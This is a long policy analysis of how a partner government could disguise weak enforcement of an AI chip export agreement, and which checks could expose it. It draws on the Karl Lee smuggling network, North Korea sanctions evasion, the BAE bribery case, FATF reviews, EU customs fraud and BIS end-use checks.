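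*Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu 2018), written for King's College London, concluded that Lee was "almost certainly" still active in the port city of Dalian four years after the federal indictment. Liu used Chinese court records, company registries, online classified advertisements and trade data. The network kept changing its companies' owners and officers, while the core people and the factory stayed the same. Lee's relatives acted as sales representatives, lawyers and shareholders, and he had apparently registered shares in the name of a dead woman, probably his mother.

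Some of Liu's evidence suggests Chinese enforcement. In 2015 and 2016 Lee's companies sued Chinese suppliers who had refused to complete sales, in some cases after local export-control officials had intervened. Those officials were doing roughly what the United States wanted, but outsiders learned of it only because Lee, a smuggler, went to court. In September 2018 local authorities also ordered Lee's graphite company to stop work, officially for environmental reasons. They may have been concerned about pollution or wanted to shut down an embarrassing exporter without saying so.

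Lee then seems to have gone to prison. A 2023 German documentary presents circumstantial evidence that the Chinese authorities arrested him in 2019. His older brother said he could not reach Lee, and a neighbour in Dalian said Lee was in jail. An edit adding the arrest to his Chinese Wikipedia page disappeared about half an hour later. American officials who had talked a lot about Lee also went quiet around that time. According to Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, the imprisonment was likely part of a secret deal between the two governments.

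If so, China did what the Americans had wanted for years and got almost no public credit for it. The US government may have known, but Congress, American allies and other UN members could not count it in China's favour. The arrest also would not have deterred smugglers who never heard of it. China may have kept it quiet for reasons such as not wanting to look as if it were taking orders from Washington. Under a pact, a confidential notice would let the other government give its partner credit for enforcement, but it would not deter other offenders.

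Lee's imprisonment, if it happened, did not shut down his network. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, whom they accuse of using one of Lee's companies to supply Iran with missile-grade graphite. The alleged scheme ran from at least March 2019 to September 2022, mostly after Lee's reported arrest. Qiao was still at large when Krzyzaniak wrote.

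It is less clear how active the network remained. The film crew walked into the company's factory in August 2021 and found rusted machinery and nobody at work. Two months later a satellite image showed a truck beside the warehouse. The company was still on the Chinese register in 2023 with at least eight employees, and Lee's younger brother, who owns 76% of it, said the factory was running. The two payments that prosecutors traced were only several thousand dollars each. Krzyzaniak's conclusion that the network was still active seems right, but it may well have been much smaller than before.

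An American case referral that named only Lee would have let China report complete success. In a useful referral, the United States would also list the factory, companies, bank accounts and relatives, and ask what had happened to each. Outsiders could check several of these using satellite images and company registers, even if they never learned where Lee was. They would still know little about the wider trade. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* uses Iranian customs data to put the number of air shipments to Iran's Defence Ministry at about 1,300 in the first half of 2026, but it does not mention Lee's network.

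### Court records, sentences and seized assets

A published judgment is better evidence than a neighbour's remark because it records the offender's name, the details of the offence and the sentence. In 2020, Chinese courts uploaded 19.2 million documents to China Judgments Online, a public website the Supreme People's Court launched in 2013. The figure fell to 10.4 million in 2022 and about 5.1 million in 2023, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026).

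Criminal judgments, which matter most here, became much scarcer. The South China Morning Post reported that the website had about 76% of those from 2018 but only about 8% of those from 2022. Suppose American officials have named a man and think it equally likely that a court convicted him and that nobody ever tried him. If they searched the website and found nothing, the probability of a conviction would fall from 50% to 19% at the 2018 publication rate but only to 48% at the 2022 rate, so the search would hardly be worth making. This calculation assumes that courts publish smuggling cases as often as others. They probably publish a smaller share of cases involving missile parts or AI chips, because the rules let them withhold state secrets.

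Courts have also taken judgments down after publishing them. Wu and Yang report in *Missing Cases in China's Courts* that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared between 2020 and 2021. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) attribute the deletions to a mixture of concerns, many of them ad hoc. A missing judgment is therefore poor evidence that anyone is hiding that particular case. A partner would be wise to copy judgments as soon as they appear.

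Publication has partly recovered since 2024. The total on the website rose from 160 million documents in January 2026 to more than 166 million in July, a pace of about 12 million a year. Wu and Yang don't yet know whether criminal cases are part of the recovery.

Researchers can estimate how many cases a Chinese court has left unpublished, because each division of the court numbers its cases in order. The method comes from the Second World War, when statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If the highest number among *k* published cases is *m*, the estimated total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. In an example from the China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, a court has published seven cases, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. The estimated total is 11 + 11/7 − 1, or about 12, so roughly five are missing. When Wu and Yang's team compared its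 estimates with known totals, the median error for criminal cases was 4.1%.

These estimates count missing cases without identifying their subject, so they can't show whether a court tried any chip smugglers. But they could help test a judgment that China handed over in reply to a case referral, because its case number would have to fit the court's sequence and not belong to another case. This works only if courts publish the numbers. By January 2026 many had been blacking them out, along with the judges' names, until the Supreme People's Court told them to stop.

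American courts are more open than Chinese ones, so each partner would have different amounts of evidence about the other. China can read the charges in most American chip-smuggling cases, while the United States might find nothing about an equally serious Chinese case. Chinese enforcement would then look weaker than it was. But published charges don't always lead to a trial. American prosecutors indicted Lee twice and never got him into a courtroom.

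A judgment also shows only the sentence the court ordered. Outsiders can't tell whether the offender served five years or went home after five months. A government that wants to look strict can also stage trials or keep penalties light. The other partner would need further evidence, such as prison records or a meeting between one of its officials and the prisoner.

Seized goods are easier to check than prisoners, because inspectors can count them. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government is seeking to keep 50 Nvidia H200 chips from one alleged smuggling attempt. A foreign partner could compare such chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, then return a year later to check whether the chips were still in storage or had a certificate of destruction. A frozen bank account is weaker evidence, because a shell company may keep very little money in it.

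Sometimes an offender's behaviour shows that a seizure hurt. Lee's companies began their series of lawsuits around the time the United States seized his American assets, and Liu thinks they may have been trying to recover the losses. Even then, they kept the same factory and core staff.

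## How can a government disguise weak enforcement?

When Chinese diplomats heard American complaints about Karl Lee, they asked for further reports rather than refusing to act. A partner that wanted to avoid enforcing an AI agreement would probably do much the same, because an open refusal could end the agreement, while a late, partial or badly targeted effort nearly always has an innocent explanation.

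The table follows a case from passing a law to preventing a restart. The last column lists evidence that would help the other partner tell shirking from an honest failure.

| Step | What a shirking partner does | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Passes strict laws but funds few officers | Money is short everywhere | Whether the agency asked for more, and who refused |
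| Searching | Raids small or expendable targets | Small offenders are easier to catch | Whether officers trace the goods and money back to the organisers |
| Inspecting | Warns the target | A clerk gossiped, or the law requires notice | Whether surprise visits find much more than announced ones |
| Choosing cases | Spares useful clients | Well-connected firms have better lawyers | Whether equally strong cases end differently |
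| Answering case referrals | Replies late, or asks for more detail | Translation and legal checks take time | Dates in the file, and how fast it handles its own urgent requests |
| Judging evidence | Calls the evidence too weak | Estimates really are uncertain | Whether it names the evidence it would accept |
| Punishing | Imposes light penalties | The offender confessed or was a minor figure | Sentences for similar crimes that hurt the government itself |
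| Preventing a restart | Tolerates a successor company | New companies are cheap and look unrelated | Whether the staff, address and equipment are the same |

Passing a law is easy, which is one reason reviews of countries' anti-money-laundering rules so often find good laws and poor results. Raids take more effort but can also be just for show. Suppose Chinese police respond to the American tip about the firm imagined at the start by arresting a lorry driver and seizing 50 of the firm's 1,600 chips. The driver may be the only person they could find, or they may have chosen him because he was expendable. His phone and delivery papers should lead to whoever hired him. If the police follow those leads and request the bank records, they are probably trying to enforce the agreement, even if the investigation then stalls.

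A partner can test whether sites are being warned of inspections by varying how much notice its own officers get. Suppose officers make 40 inspections and learn of 20, chosen at random, only an hour beforehand. They find violations at six of those 20 sites, but at only one of the 20 with normal notice. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 5% of the time, so somebody is probably leaking the inspection plans. The leak could come from a bribed clerk rather than a minister, so it is worth watching whether anyone loses their job over it.

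Favouritism is easier to see across many referrals than in one. If a partner acts on nine out of ten referrals about ordinary firms but only two out of ten about firms the state partly owns, it should have to explain the difference. Large firms have more complicated accounts and better lawyers, which could explain part of the gap, so the fairest comparison is of steps that lawyers can't block, such as opening a file or asking customs for records.

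Delay may be the most useful way for a government to disguise weak enforcement of an AI agreement. The firm's 1,600 chips need only about a week to reach the amount of training that the MIRI draft bans, so a partner that took a month to answer a referral would let the run finish without refusing to act.

### Oil and coal for North Korea

The UN sanctions on North Korea are a fairly close parallel to a joint pact, since the United States, China and Russia all voted for them and must enforce them. In 2017 the Security Council banned North Korea's coal exports and capped its imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. China and Russia, North Korea's main suppliers, are also its friends, so they have stronger reasons to go easy on it than a pact partner would have with most third parties.

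North Korea gets around the cap on its oil imports partly through ship-to-ship transfers, in which one tanker pumps oil into another at sea. Foreign tankers also deliver oil directly to the port of Nampo. The UN Panel of Experts, eight people appointed by the secretary-general, used to investigate this trade. According to its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020), the United States counted tanker deliveries between January and October 2019 and estimated that they brought in almost three times the annual cap if the tankers were one-third full, and almost eight times if they were full.

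In June 2019 the United States and 25 other countries asked the UN sanctions committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded its cap on refined petroleum imports and to halt further deliveries. Russia said a decision would be premature, and China wanted more evidence. Both countries had blocked a similar request in July 2018, the South China Morning Post reported.

Their objection had some basis, but the uncertainties were far too small to matter. A satellite image can show a tanker at a terminal, but not how much oil is inside it. On the American count, though, the tankers would have had to average about one-eighth full to stay within the cap. The council had also set the cap in barrels while suppliers reported their sales in tons, and nobody had agreed on a conversion rate. But the roughly 53,600 tons that China and Russia had declared for 2019 come to between 343,000 and 450,000 barrels,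 depending on the type of fuel, which is a small uncertainty beside a breach of three to eight times the limit. The experts had repeatedly asked the committee to choose a single rate, and a government that really found the arithmetic unclear could have agreed to one.

The objections also stayed much the same as the evidence changed. In 2020, China and Russia dismissed a new finding as "based on assumptions and estimations", according to the Taipei Times (2020). For 2021, 50 countries put North Korea's imports at 525,000 barrels or more, according to NK News' *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*. That minimum is only 5% over the cap, so doubts about how full the tankers were would have been much more reasonable than in 2019. China and Russia rejected both findings. They also disputed the figures for 2023, when 55 countries counted at least 87 deliveries by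 mid-September, according to NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024). A partner that objects equally to a narrow breach and an enormous one probably isn't objecting because of the quality of the evidence.

At a security conference in Singapore in June 2019, acting US defence secretary Patrick Shanahan gave his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, what looked like a coffee-table book. AP's *US gift to China shows North Korea sanctions go unenforced* describes its 32 pages of photographs and satellite images of North Korean ships collecting and delivering oil, many stamped with dates and locations. Shanahan suggested that the two navies could work together to stop the transfers. Wei seemed taken aback to receive a gift and, once he saw what it was, quickly handed it to his staff.

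The book was in effect a case referral, and it made it hard for China to claim ignorance. China could still argue that foreign ships in international waters were not its responsibility. One of the tankers in the book, the *New Regent*, had been banned from ports worldwide since October 2018, but it made at least two more deliveries to Nampo between May and July 2019, around the time of the meeting. Its last known buyer was a company registered in Hong Kong, so the authorities there could have started by investigating that company.

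China had fewer excuses for weak enforcement against the coal trade, because much of the coal ended up on its own territory, where it had a duty to inspect such cargo. One UN member state told the experts that barges of Chinese origin made 47 deliveries of North Korean coal to three ports in Hangzhou Bay between May and August 2019. Other barges took coal up the Yangtze. Some were more than 100 metres long. A couple of the experts thought this information needed more corroboration. But Nichols reports in *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters* that a photograph from 10 October 2019 showed eight North Korean ships, several of them carrying banned coal, at anchor off the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan.

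China's answers to specific questions were not much help. The UN Panel of Experts asked about the *Yun Hong 8*, a Chinese-flagged tanker that had called at Nampo at least ten times in 2019. China replied that a "serious lack of accuracy" in the information made it very difficult to investigate. Yet the owner of a South Korean ship that had supplied the tanker at sea produced delivery receipts, payment records and photographs of the flow meters. That doesn't prove that China could have found the tanker's owner, but it shows that there were records to work with.

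Several of the companies behind these ships also disappeared quickly. The *Tianyou* changed hands in May 2019 and was delivering oil to Nampo two months later. Hong Kong's register shows that the seller and the buyer both dissolved on 22 November. Three companies linked to other tankers shared an address, but it belonged to a registration agent that may serve many unrelated clients. A shared history is a better sign that one company succeeded another. All Sefety owned and managed two tankers until May 2019, when each passed to a different new company. Both new companies gave the same address. As with Karl Lee's network, an official who looked only at the current company name would miss the connection.

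China did enforce the sanctions seriously at times. In February 2017 it suspended coal imports from North Korea for the rest of the year, and its customs figures show that its total imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. Those figures leave out smuggled goods, but AP noted that the sanctions did hurt North Korea's economy. They could hardly have hurt it much without China's help, because more than 90% of North Korea's foreign trade had gone through China. Enforcement then seems to have weakened, since North Korea's estimated coal exports almost tripled between the first four months of 2019 and the next four.

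Trade fell again in 2021, this time because North Korea had closed its own borders against Covid-19. The UN Panel of Experts reported much lower coal exports and a substantial drop in oil imports. Anyone who judged China's enforcement only by how much illicit trade got through would have wrongly credited China with the drop. When North Korea's border closure eased in 2022, the Panel found mostly the same networks and ships evading sanctions, by the same methods and in the same places.

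The Security Council had to renew the experts' mandate regularly. In March 2024 China and Russia repeatedly objected to American drafts to extend it, according to Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the council's work. Russia then vetoed the renewal, while China abstained (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The day after the panel closed, the White House said that Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels of refined petroleum to North Korea in March alone, about a third of the annual cap (Hydrocarbon Processing, *U.S. White House*, 2024).

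Some of the monitoring continued without the panel. Lloyd's List reported that in 2025 the Open Source Centre, a London research group, told the Security Council about at least 18 voyages by six ships from North Korean ports, all but one of them to China. According to Marine Link, the American ambassador accused the Chinese authorities of "looking the other way", while China insists that it fully implements the sanctions. Private researchers can track ships, but they can't demand answers from governments as the UN experts could. An AI pact would be safer if its monitors stayed in place until both partners agreed to remove them, so that neither could end the monitoring by refusing to renew a mandate.

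### Britain and the BAE investigation

Democracies and American allies also drop cases when pursuing them would do too much harm to their own interests. In July 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether the arms company BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with its Al-Yamamah contracts to supply military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Britain had joined the 1997 anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Article 5 of the convention forbids governments from letting national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence such a case.

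According to the High Court's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), BAE told the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, in November 2005 that the investigation would almost certainly cost Britain its largest export contract in a decade. Ministers added arguments about trade, terrorism and the Middle East. They suggested that Article 5 might not apply to an "early view" of whether an investigation was viable. The SFO official in charge of the case answered that any big inquiry into defence contracts has economic and political consequences, so the convention would mean nothing if those could be considered. In January 2006 the attorney general and the SFO's director decided to continue the investigation.

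That July, investigators were about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. According to the account the court accepted, Saudi representatives then threatened to cancel a contract for Typhoon fighter jets and end close intelligence co-operation unless the investigation stopped. In October a senior SFO official wrote that the government's arguments were the same ones it had made the year before. On 8 December Prime Minister Tony Blair urged the attorney general to reconsider on national-security grounds. He acknowledged what Article 5 prohibited but still mentioned the Typhoon negotiations. The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, dropped the case six days later, citing the danger to British lives.

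Wardle may well have been sincere, since the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia had told him that lives on British streets were at risk. The High Court ruled in April 2008 that he had acted unlawfully, but in July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had acted within his discretion, according to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008). The Corner House and CAAT, the two campaign groups that had brought the case, noted in *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008) that the judges had called the Saudi threat "ugly and obviously unwelcome".

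The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) examined what the government had done about the Saudi threat, since the threat alone didn't settle whether Britain had kept its promise. The SFO never consulted the security services directly and relied heavily on the ambassador, who had apparently taken part in the Typhoon fighter negotiations. The attorney general did speak to the head of intelligence, on the day the case ended, and heard that the Saudis "might" withdraw co-operation. The examiners found no sign that Britain had protested to the Saudi government after the threats or asked its allies for help. None of this proves that the fighter contract was the real motive, but a government determined to keep its promise would have looked harder for a way to keep it.

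Britain also publicly admitted in June 2007 that it had withheld key information from the OECD's working group, according to Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007). The examiners later sent 125 questions and got back a long memo that left many unanswered. Its passages weren't matched to the questions, so the examiners had trouble working out what was missing. They filled many of the gaps with documents that the government had released in the campaign groups' lawsuit. Examiners would find far less if a government shut down a similar case in a country without independent courts.

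The working group had ordered this extra review in March 2007, when it also restated its "serious concerns" about the case (OECD, 2007). In October 2008 it said it was disappointed with Britain, demanded quarterly written progress reports, and warned that foreign business partners might need to take more care with British companies. The examiners also recommended that Britain consider reopening the case if circumstances changed, but none of these measures was a penalty.

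The review also found other items from the table in Britain. Reformers had been asking for a clearer bribery law since 1998, and the government had produced consultations and a draft bill but no major reform. It had also refused a request to reserve money for the SFO's foreign-bribery unit. Dawn's *UK slammed over laws to curb bribery* (2008) reported that Britain had not successfully prosecuted a single company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the convention. Its first conviction of any kind for foreign bribery came in August 2008, when the head of a small security firm got a suspended five-month sentence for paying £83,000 in bribes over a £210,000 contract. He had made a plea agreement, which is the usual innocent explanation for leniency.

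Britain's enforcement did improve. By August 2008 it had 24 open investigations and a specialised police unit, and in 2010 Parliament passed a new Bribery Act. WilmerHale's *An Overview Of The OECD's Phase 4 Report* (2017) reports that an OECD review in 2017 found Britain had become significantly better at detecting foreign bribery. Pressure from other members may have helped, but the improvement took many years.

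An AI pact could run into the same problem if a forbidden project belongs to a country that hosts American bases or sells China much of its oil. That country could threaten one partner much as the Saudis threatened Britain. If the pact lets either partner drop a case for reasons of national security, it should at least require that partner to tell the other at once and list the alternatives it tried.

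### Cannot or will not?

Most partners that shirk enforcement could claim they lacked the capacity for it, though Britain couldn't in the BAE case because its investigators were close to getting the bank records. Lack of capacity is the hardest excuse to test because it is often true and can explain almost everything in the table at once. Suppose a competent agency had a 30% chance of making each of five different mistakes in a case. If the mistakes were independent, all five would happen only about 0.2% of the time. But in a badly run agency, a shortage of trained staff can cause slow replies, small raids and weak prosecutions, so the mistakes aren't independent. A long list of failures is therefore unlikely to be bad luck, but it could result from either incompetence or shirking.

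The most useful comparison is between how well officers enforce the AI agreement and how well the same officers enforce rules their government cares about. Suppose the United States sends China ten precise tips about drugs in containers at a particular port, and ten equally precise ones about AI chips. Officers find the drugs eight times and the chips twice. The gap is suspicious, but it isn't conclusive, because dogs can smell drugs and a smuggled server looks like a legal one. The number of containers the officers opened is better evidence. If they opened all ten in the drug cases and only two in the chip cases, the difficulty of recognising a chip can't explain the difference.

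Some enforcement tasks need almost no capacity, so failing at them is better evidence that a government is unwilling to enforce. A poor country may be unable to patrol its waters, but it can answer a letter or remove a ship from its register. In December 2019 Sierra Leone's maritime administration told the UN that five tankers flying its flag had delivered oil to North Korea. Its notice was late and left out some shipments, but shipping databases list none of the five under its flag after October 2019. China has far greater resources, and the ships off Ningbo-Zhoushan were anchored in its own waters, so finding them would not have required a long search.

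An agency that is only short of staff should miss smugglers who supply its government's enemies about as often as those who supply its friends. If nearly all the smugglers it misses supply friends, a staff shortage is a poor explanation, although smugglers with friends in government may also be better at hiding.

The officials unwilling to enforce an agreement may be local ones, not those in the capital. For example, officials at a Chinese river port may let coal barges in against Beijing's orders because the coal brings work. Beijing's response once it learns of this is better evidence of its intentions than the original failure. It can discipline the port's managers or send inspectors from another province. If the next barge docks at the same pier under the same managers, Beijing has probably accepted the trade.

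The other partner can also offer free scanners to a government that says it has too few. This would remove a shirking government's excuse, and an honest one would have good reason to accept. Even an honest government might refuse American equipment for fear of spying, so the offer should include money to buy scanners from a supplier of its choice. Acceptance proves less than refusal, because a shirker can take the scanners and leave them switched off. The partner could then use usage logs and surprise visits to check whether anyone was running them.

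A government partly decides its own capacity, so it may be unable to enforce an agreement this year because it was unwilling to build that capacity last year. The United States could use lack of capacity as an excuse as easily as China could. If Congress refused the White House's request for a larger budget for BIS, the US export-control agency, the administration could truthfully say that it lacked the staff, but China would face the same weak enforcement as if the administration had chosen it.

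International law can give a partner a reason to keep its enforcement capacity low. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the judges required a state to use the means reasonably available to it, so a state with fewer means may owe less. To remove that incentive, the partners could agree on minimum numbers of officers, scanners and inspections when they sign, before either is under suspicion. A partner that later fell below them would be in breach, whatever the reason for the shortage.

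## Which checks have exposed weak enforcement elsewhere?

A partner could meet every agreed minimum for officers, scanners and inspections and still catch hardly anyone. Financial regulators, customs investigators and academics have all dealt with enforcement that looked adequate but was weak, and an AI agreement could use several of their methods for exposing it.

### Rating laws and results separately

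The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering and has countries review one another's enforcement. It used to assess mainly countries' laws, but now it also rates how well they work in practice. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries assessed had only low or moderate effectiveness at preventing laundering through private firms such as banks, law firms and estate agents.

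The first of these two figures covers all 40 of FATF's recommendations and the second covers one area of work, so they are not quite comparable. A fairer comparison comes from shell companies, where about 52% of countries had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were substantially effective at applying them.

A review takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. Assessors from other countries spend about four months checking the country's laws, then visit to judge its results in 11 areas. They decide beforehand where to look hardest, based on the country's risks. The country has to prove that its measures work, so a lack of evidence counts against it. It can comment on the draft report, but it has no say in choosing the assessors and no vote when FATF's members discuss the assessors' findings. The other members can overrule the assessors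 only by consensus.

One of the most useful checks is to compare a country's convictions with its main risks. FATF found that the two often didn't match, and that prosecutions were especially rare in complex or cross-border cases. In a chip pact, the same comparison could expose a partner that raids only small targets. If most forbidden chips leave through one container port but the partner prosecutes only travellers with chips in their suitcases, it should have to explain the mismatch.

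The ratings are less useful for identifying shirkers, because 97% of countries get one of the two lowest grades, low or moderate. Grades for understanding the risks vary more, but over 80% of FATF's members did well, compared with 19% of the countries that belong only to its regional bodies. FATF's members account for about 85% of the world economy, so the difference probably reflects money and trained staff at least as much as willingness.

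FATF has since changed its method to give more weight to results and to the biggest risks, partly to stop countries from relying on easy cases. It also planned to shorten the assessment cycle from an average of ten years to six, and to make recommendations with specific actions and timelines. It has published reports under the new rules since 2025. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, last updated on 25 September 2026, lists the new grades separately from the old ones. The new grades can't simply replace the 97% figure, because assessors now rate financial firms and other businesses separately.

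Peer review would need different judges in a pact between two powers. If the country under review had no vote, its rival would decide the result alone, but if it did have a vote, it could block any criticism. The partners could draw assessors by lot from a list of third-country experts that both had approved. A review every six years would be far too slow for AI, so the assessors would have to work permanently in both countries and report every few months. They could read sensitive customs files in a secure room and publish only their grades and reasons.

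FATF's rule that the country must prove its case would be worth keeping, since it would stop a partner from benefiting merely because its files were secret. But the rule could also lead to bad grades for an honest partner with good reasons for secrecy, so the assessors would need that room.

### Comparing customs values and routes

In March 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Britain in *Commission v United Kingdom*, case C-213/19. Between 2011 and 2017, fraudsters had brought Chinese clothes and shoes through British ports at very low declared values to pay less duty. Britain, then still in the EU, collected the duty mainly for the EU's budget and kept only a fifth to a quarter as a fee. Many of the goods went on to other EU countries. Britain therefore had to make the checks while others received most of the benefit, much like a partner that seizes chips bound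 for another country.

The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, couldn't inspect clothes that shops had sold years before, so it worked from the declared prices. For each type of product, it calculated an average import price across the EU, after removing extreme values. It then treated declarations below half that average as suspicious. If trousers of a certain kind averaged €20 a kilo, for example, any declaration below €10 would be suspicious.

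The shift in trade was stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the low prices were, since some clothes really are cheap. OLAF had urged member states to use price thresholds to pick out consignments before releasing them. As other countries tightened their controls, suspicious imports shifted towards Britain, which mostly billed importers after releasing their goods. Many of those importers were shell companies that vanished without paying. In October 2017 Britain began using the thresholds at the border, which it could probably have done years earlier, and suspicious imports fell sharply.

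The court held that Britain had failed to apply effective controls. It also accepted the use of statistics to estimate the lost duty, because Britain had released the goods without the inspections that would have established their real value. The statistics were enough to prove that enforcement was weak, but they did not settle the exact loss. The European Commission had not properly proved the whole sum it claimed, about €2.7 billion, and had to recalculate it.

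Price thresholds would work less well for AI chips. The textile importers wanted to save duty, so they understated the price but named the product correctly. A chip smuggler wants to hide the product, and can declare AI servers as "office servers" at a normal price for office servers. But the buyer will still have paid the real price, so investigators could compare the customs value with the bank transfer and look for mismatches, such as a $300,000 payment for a server declared at $5,000.

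Shifts between routes would be more useful. Suppose China starts opening more containers, and suspicious server shipments through its ports fall from 100 to 40 a month while those through American ports rise from 50 to 100. The total has fallen only from 150 to 140, so most of the trade has probably moved to American ports.

That would suggest that American ports had become the easier route, but not that American officers were shirking, because smugglers will choose the weaker of two customs services even when both are good. The case against Britain was stronger because OLAF had repeatedly warned it and proposed a specific remedy. An AI pact could copy this by requiring both partners to share monthly records of individual server shipments, under a customs code that separates AI servers from ordinary ones. If trade shifted towards one partner, the other could send a warning with a proposed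 remedy, and the first would have to adopt the remedy or offer a better one by a set date. Waiting for a court would take too long, since the judgment against Britain came more than ten years after the start of the period it covered.

### Testing enforcement undercover

Seizure figures leave out the number of attempts, but undercover testers make the attempts themselves and so know the total.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used this method in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that create companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards, including FATF's, require such firms to establish who the real owner is. Some emails came from supposed customers in countries with a reputation for corruption, some hinted at a link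 to terrorism, some offered extra money, and some mentioned the rules. The researchers chose at random which firms received which version, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity, and about 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, the opposite of what their reputations suggested. Mentioning the international rules didn't make firms noticeably more careful.

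The method has limits. Many firms never replied, and they may have refused, suspected the email was fake, or missed it because of a spam filter. The researchers didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. The emails also tested private firms, not the officials who were supposed to supervise them.

Planted shipments would test officials directly. The two customs services from earlier had identical annual seizure figures, but the diligent one stops 60% of smuggled shipments and the shirking one 15%. Suppose the other partner sends ten test shipments through each and sets a pass mark of four seizures. If the chances of catching each shipment are independent, the diligent service passes about 95% of the time and the shirking one about 5%.

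Getting rivals to agree to this would be hard, because each would be allowing the other to organise smuggling through its ports. A mishandled test could look like an attack on the pact, and a real smuggler, or a government helping one, could claim to be running a test. The partners would need at least the following rules:

- A neutral office receives a sealed description of every test before the goods move, so that nobody can invent one afterwards.
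- The crates contain replicas or permanently disabled chips, since lost working chips would add to leakage.
- The people who move the crates have written immunity, and officers who find one can call a number before they arrest anyone or spend weeks on the case.
- Neither partner may send more than an agreed number each year.

Even then, each government would be tempted to find out which crates were tests. Its intelligence services could watch the neutral office or bribe someone in it, and its customs service would then get a perfect score whether or not it could catch real smugglers. It would be a warning sign if a service caught nine tests out of ten while smuggled chips stayed cheap and plentiful. The tests would also measure only the kinds of smuggling the testers had thought of. Officers might find every server hidden among toys but miss those that a corrupt freight company had labelled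 correctly and sent to the wrong country.

Test requests are probably a more realistic start, because they involve no smuggling and little danger. Testers could use a newly registered shell company to ask 200 cloud companies and chip dealers for forbidden amounts of computing. If 60 agree without asking who owns the shell company, the testers would give those names to the government concerned and try the same companies again three months later under a different name. If 55 still agree, the officials have done very little with the list. If only ten do, somebody has probably acted. The second round therefore tests enforcement, although some companies may have improved only because they suspected that the first request was fake.

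### Penalising companies when their government blocks a visit

Undercover tests need the host government's consent only once, when it signs the agreement, but an end-use check may need its cooperation every time. This lets the government obstruct checks without openly refusing them. US officials who want to inspect American goods in China depend on the Chinese government to schedule the visit. Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement at BIS, told senators in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) that it had not allowed a visit for over two years before October 2022.

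Since 7 October 2022, BIS policy has given foreign governments 60 days to allow a requested check on a company. If the government doesn't allow it in time, BIS may place the company on its Unverified List. Suppliers then can't use licence exceptions to sell to the company, and must get a signed statement from it even for goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence for the goods specified in its listing.

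The policy puts pressure on a government by penalising its companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) concedes that a company may be listed for reasons outside its control. That is unfair to a company that would have welcomed the inspectors, but it gives it a strong reason to ask its government to let them in. The bureau put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities and research institutes.

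China's behaviour changed quickly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directly credits its new Unverified List policy. On 16 December 2022, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the list after successful checks. Axelrod counted more than 90 checks in China in the first seven months, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports over 130 in the first year.

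The policy fits the timing of the improvement better than the end of China's Covid-19 restrictions does. In September 2024 Axelrod himself dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But BIS's head, Alan Estevez, was already reporting "better behavior" on 6 December 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). China dropped most of its restrictions the next day, so reopening can't explain the first visits, though it may have made later ones easier.

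Russia did not respond in the same way. By January 2024 BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States was already refusing licences to send many sensitive goods to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, so those companies had little more to lose. The threat of being moved to the Entity List seems to work only while a company still hopes to buy American goods.

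It is less clear whether China's cooperation lasted. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers visits to check goods already delivered to China and Hong Kong. There were 62 in fiscal year 2022, presumably almost all in Hong Kong, then 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The fall in 2024 could mean that BIS had cleared its backlog, that China was cooperating less, or that BIS was asking for fewer visits. Even in 2023, there was only about one visit for every 8,000 exports, although most of those exports had nothing to do with AI.

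The figures show that China will admit foreign inspectors when refusal would hurt its companies. They don't show that it would police a third party, because China is the destination of these goods rather than a partner in stopping them.

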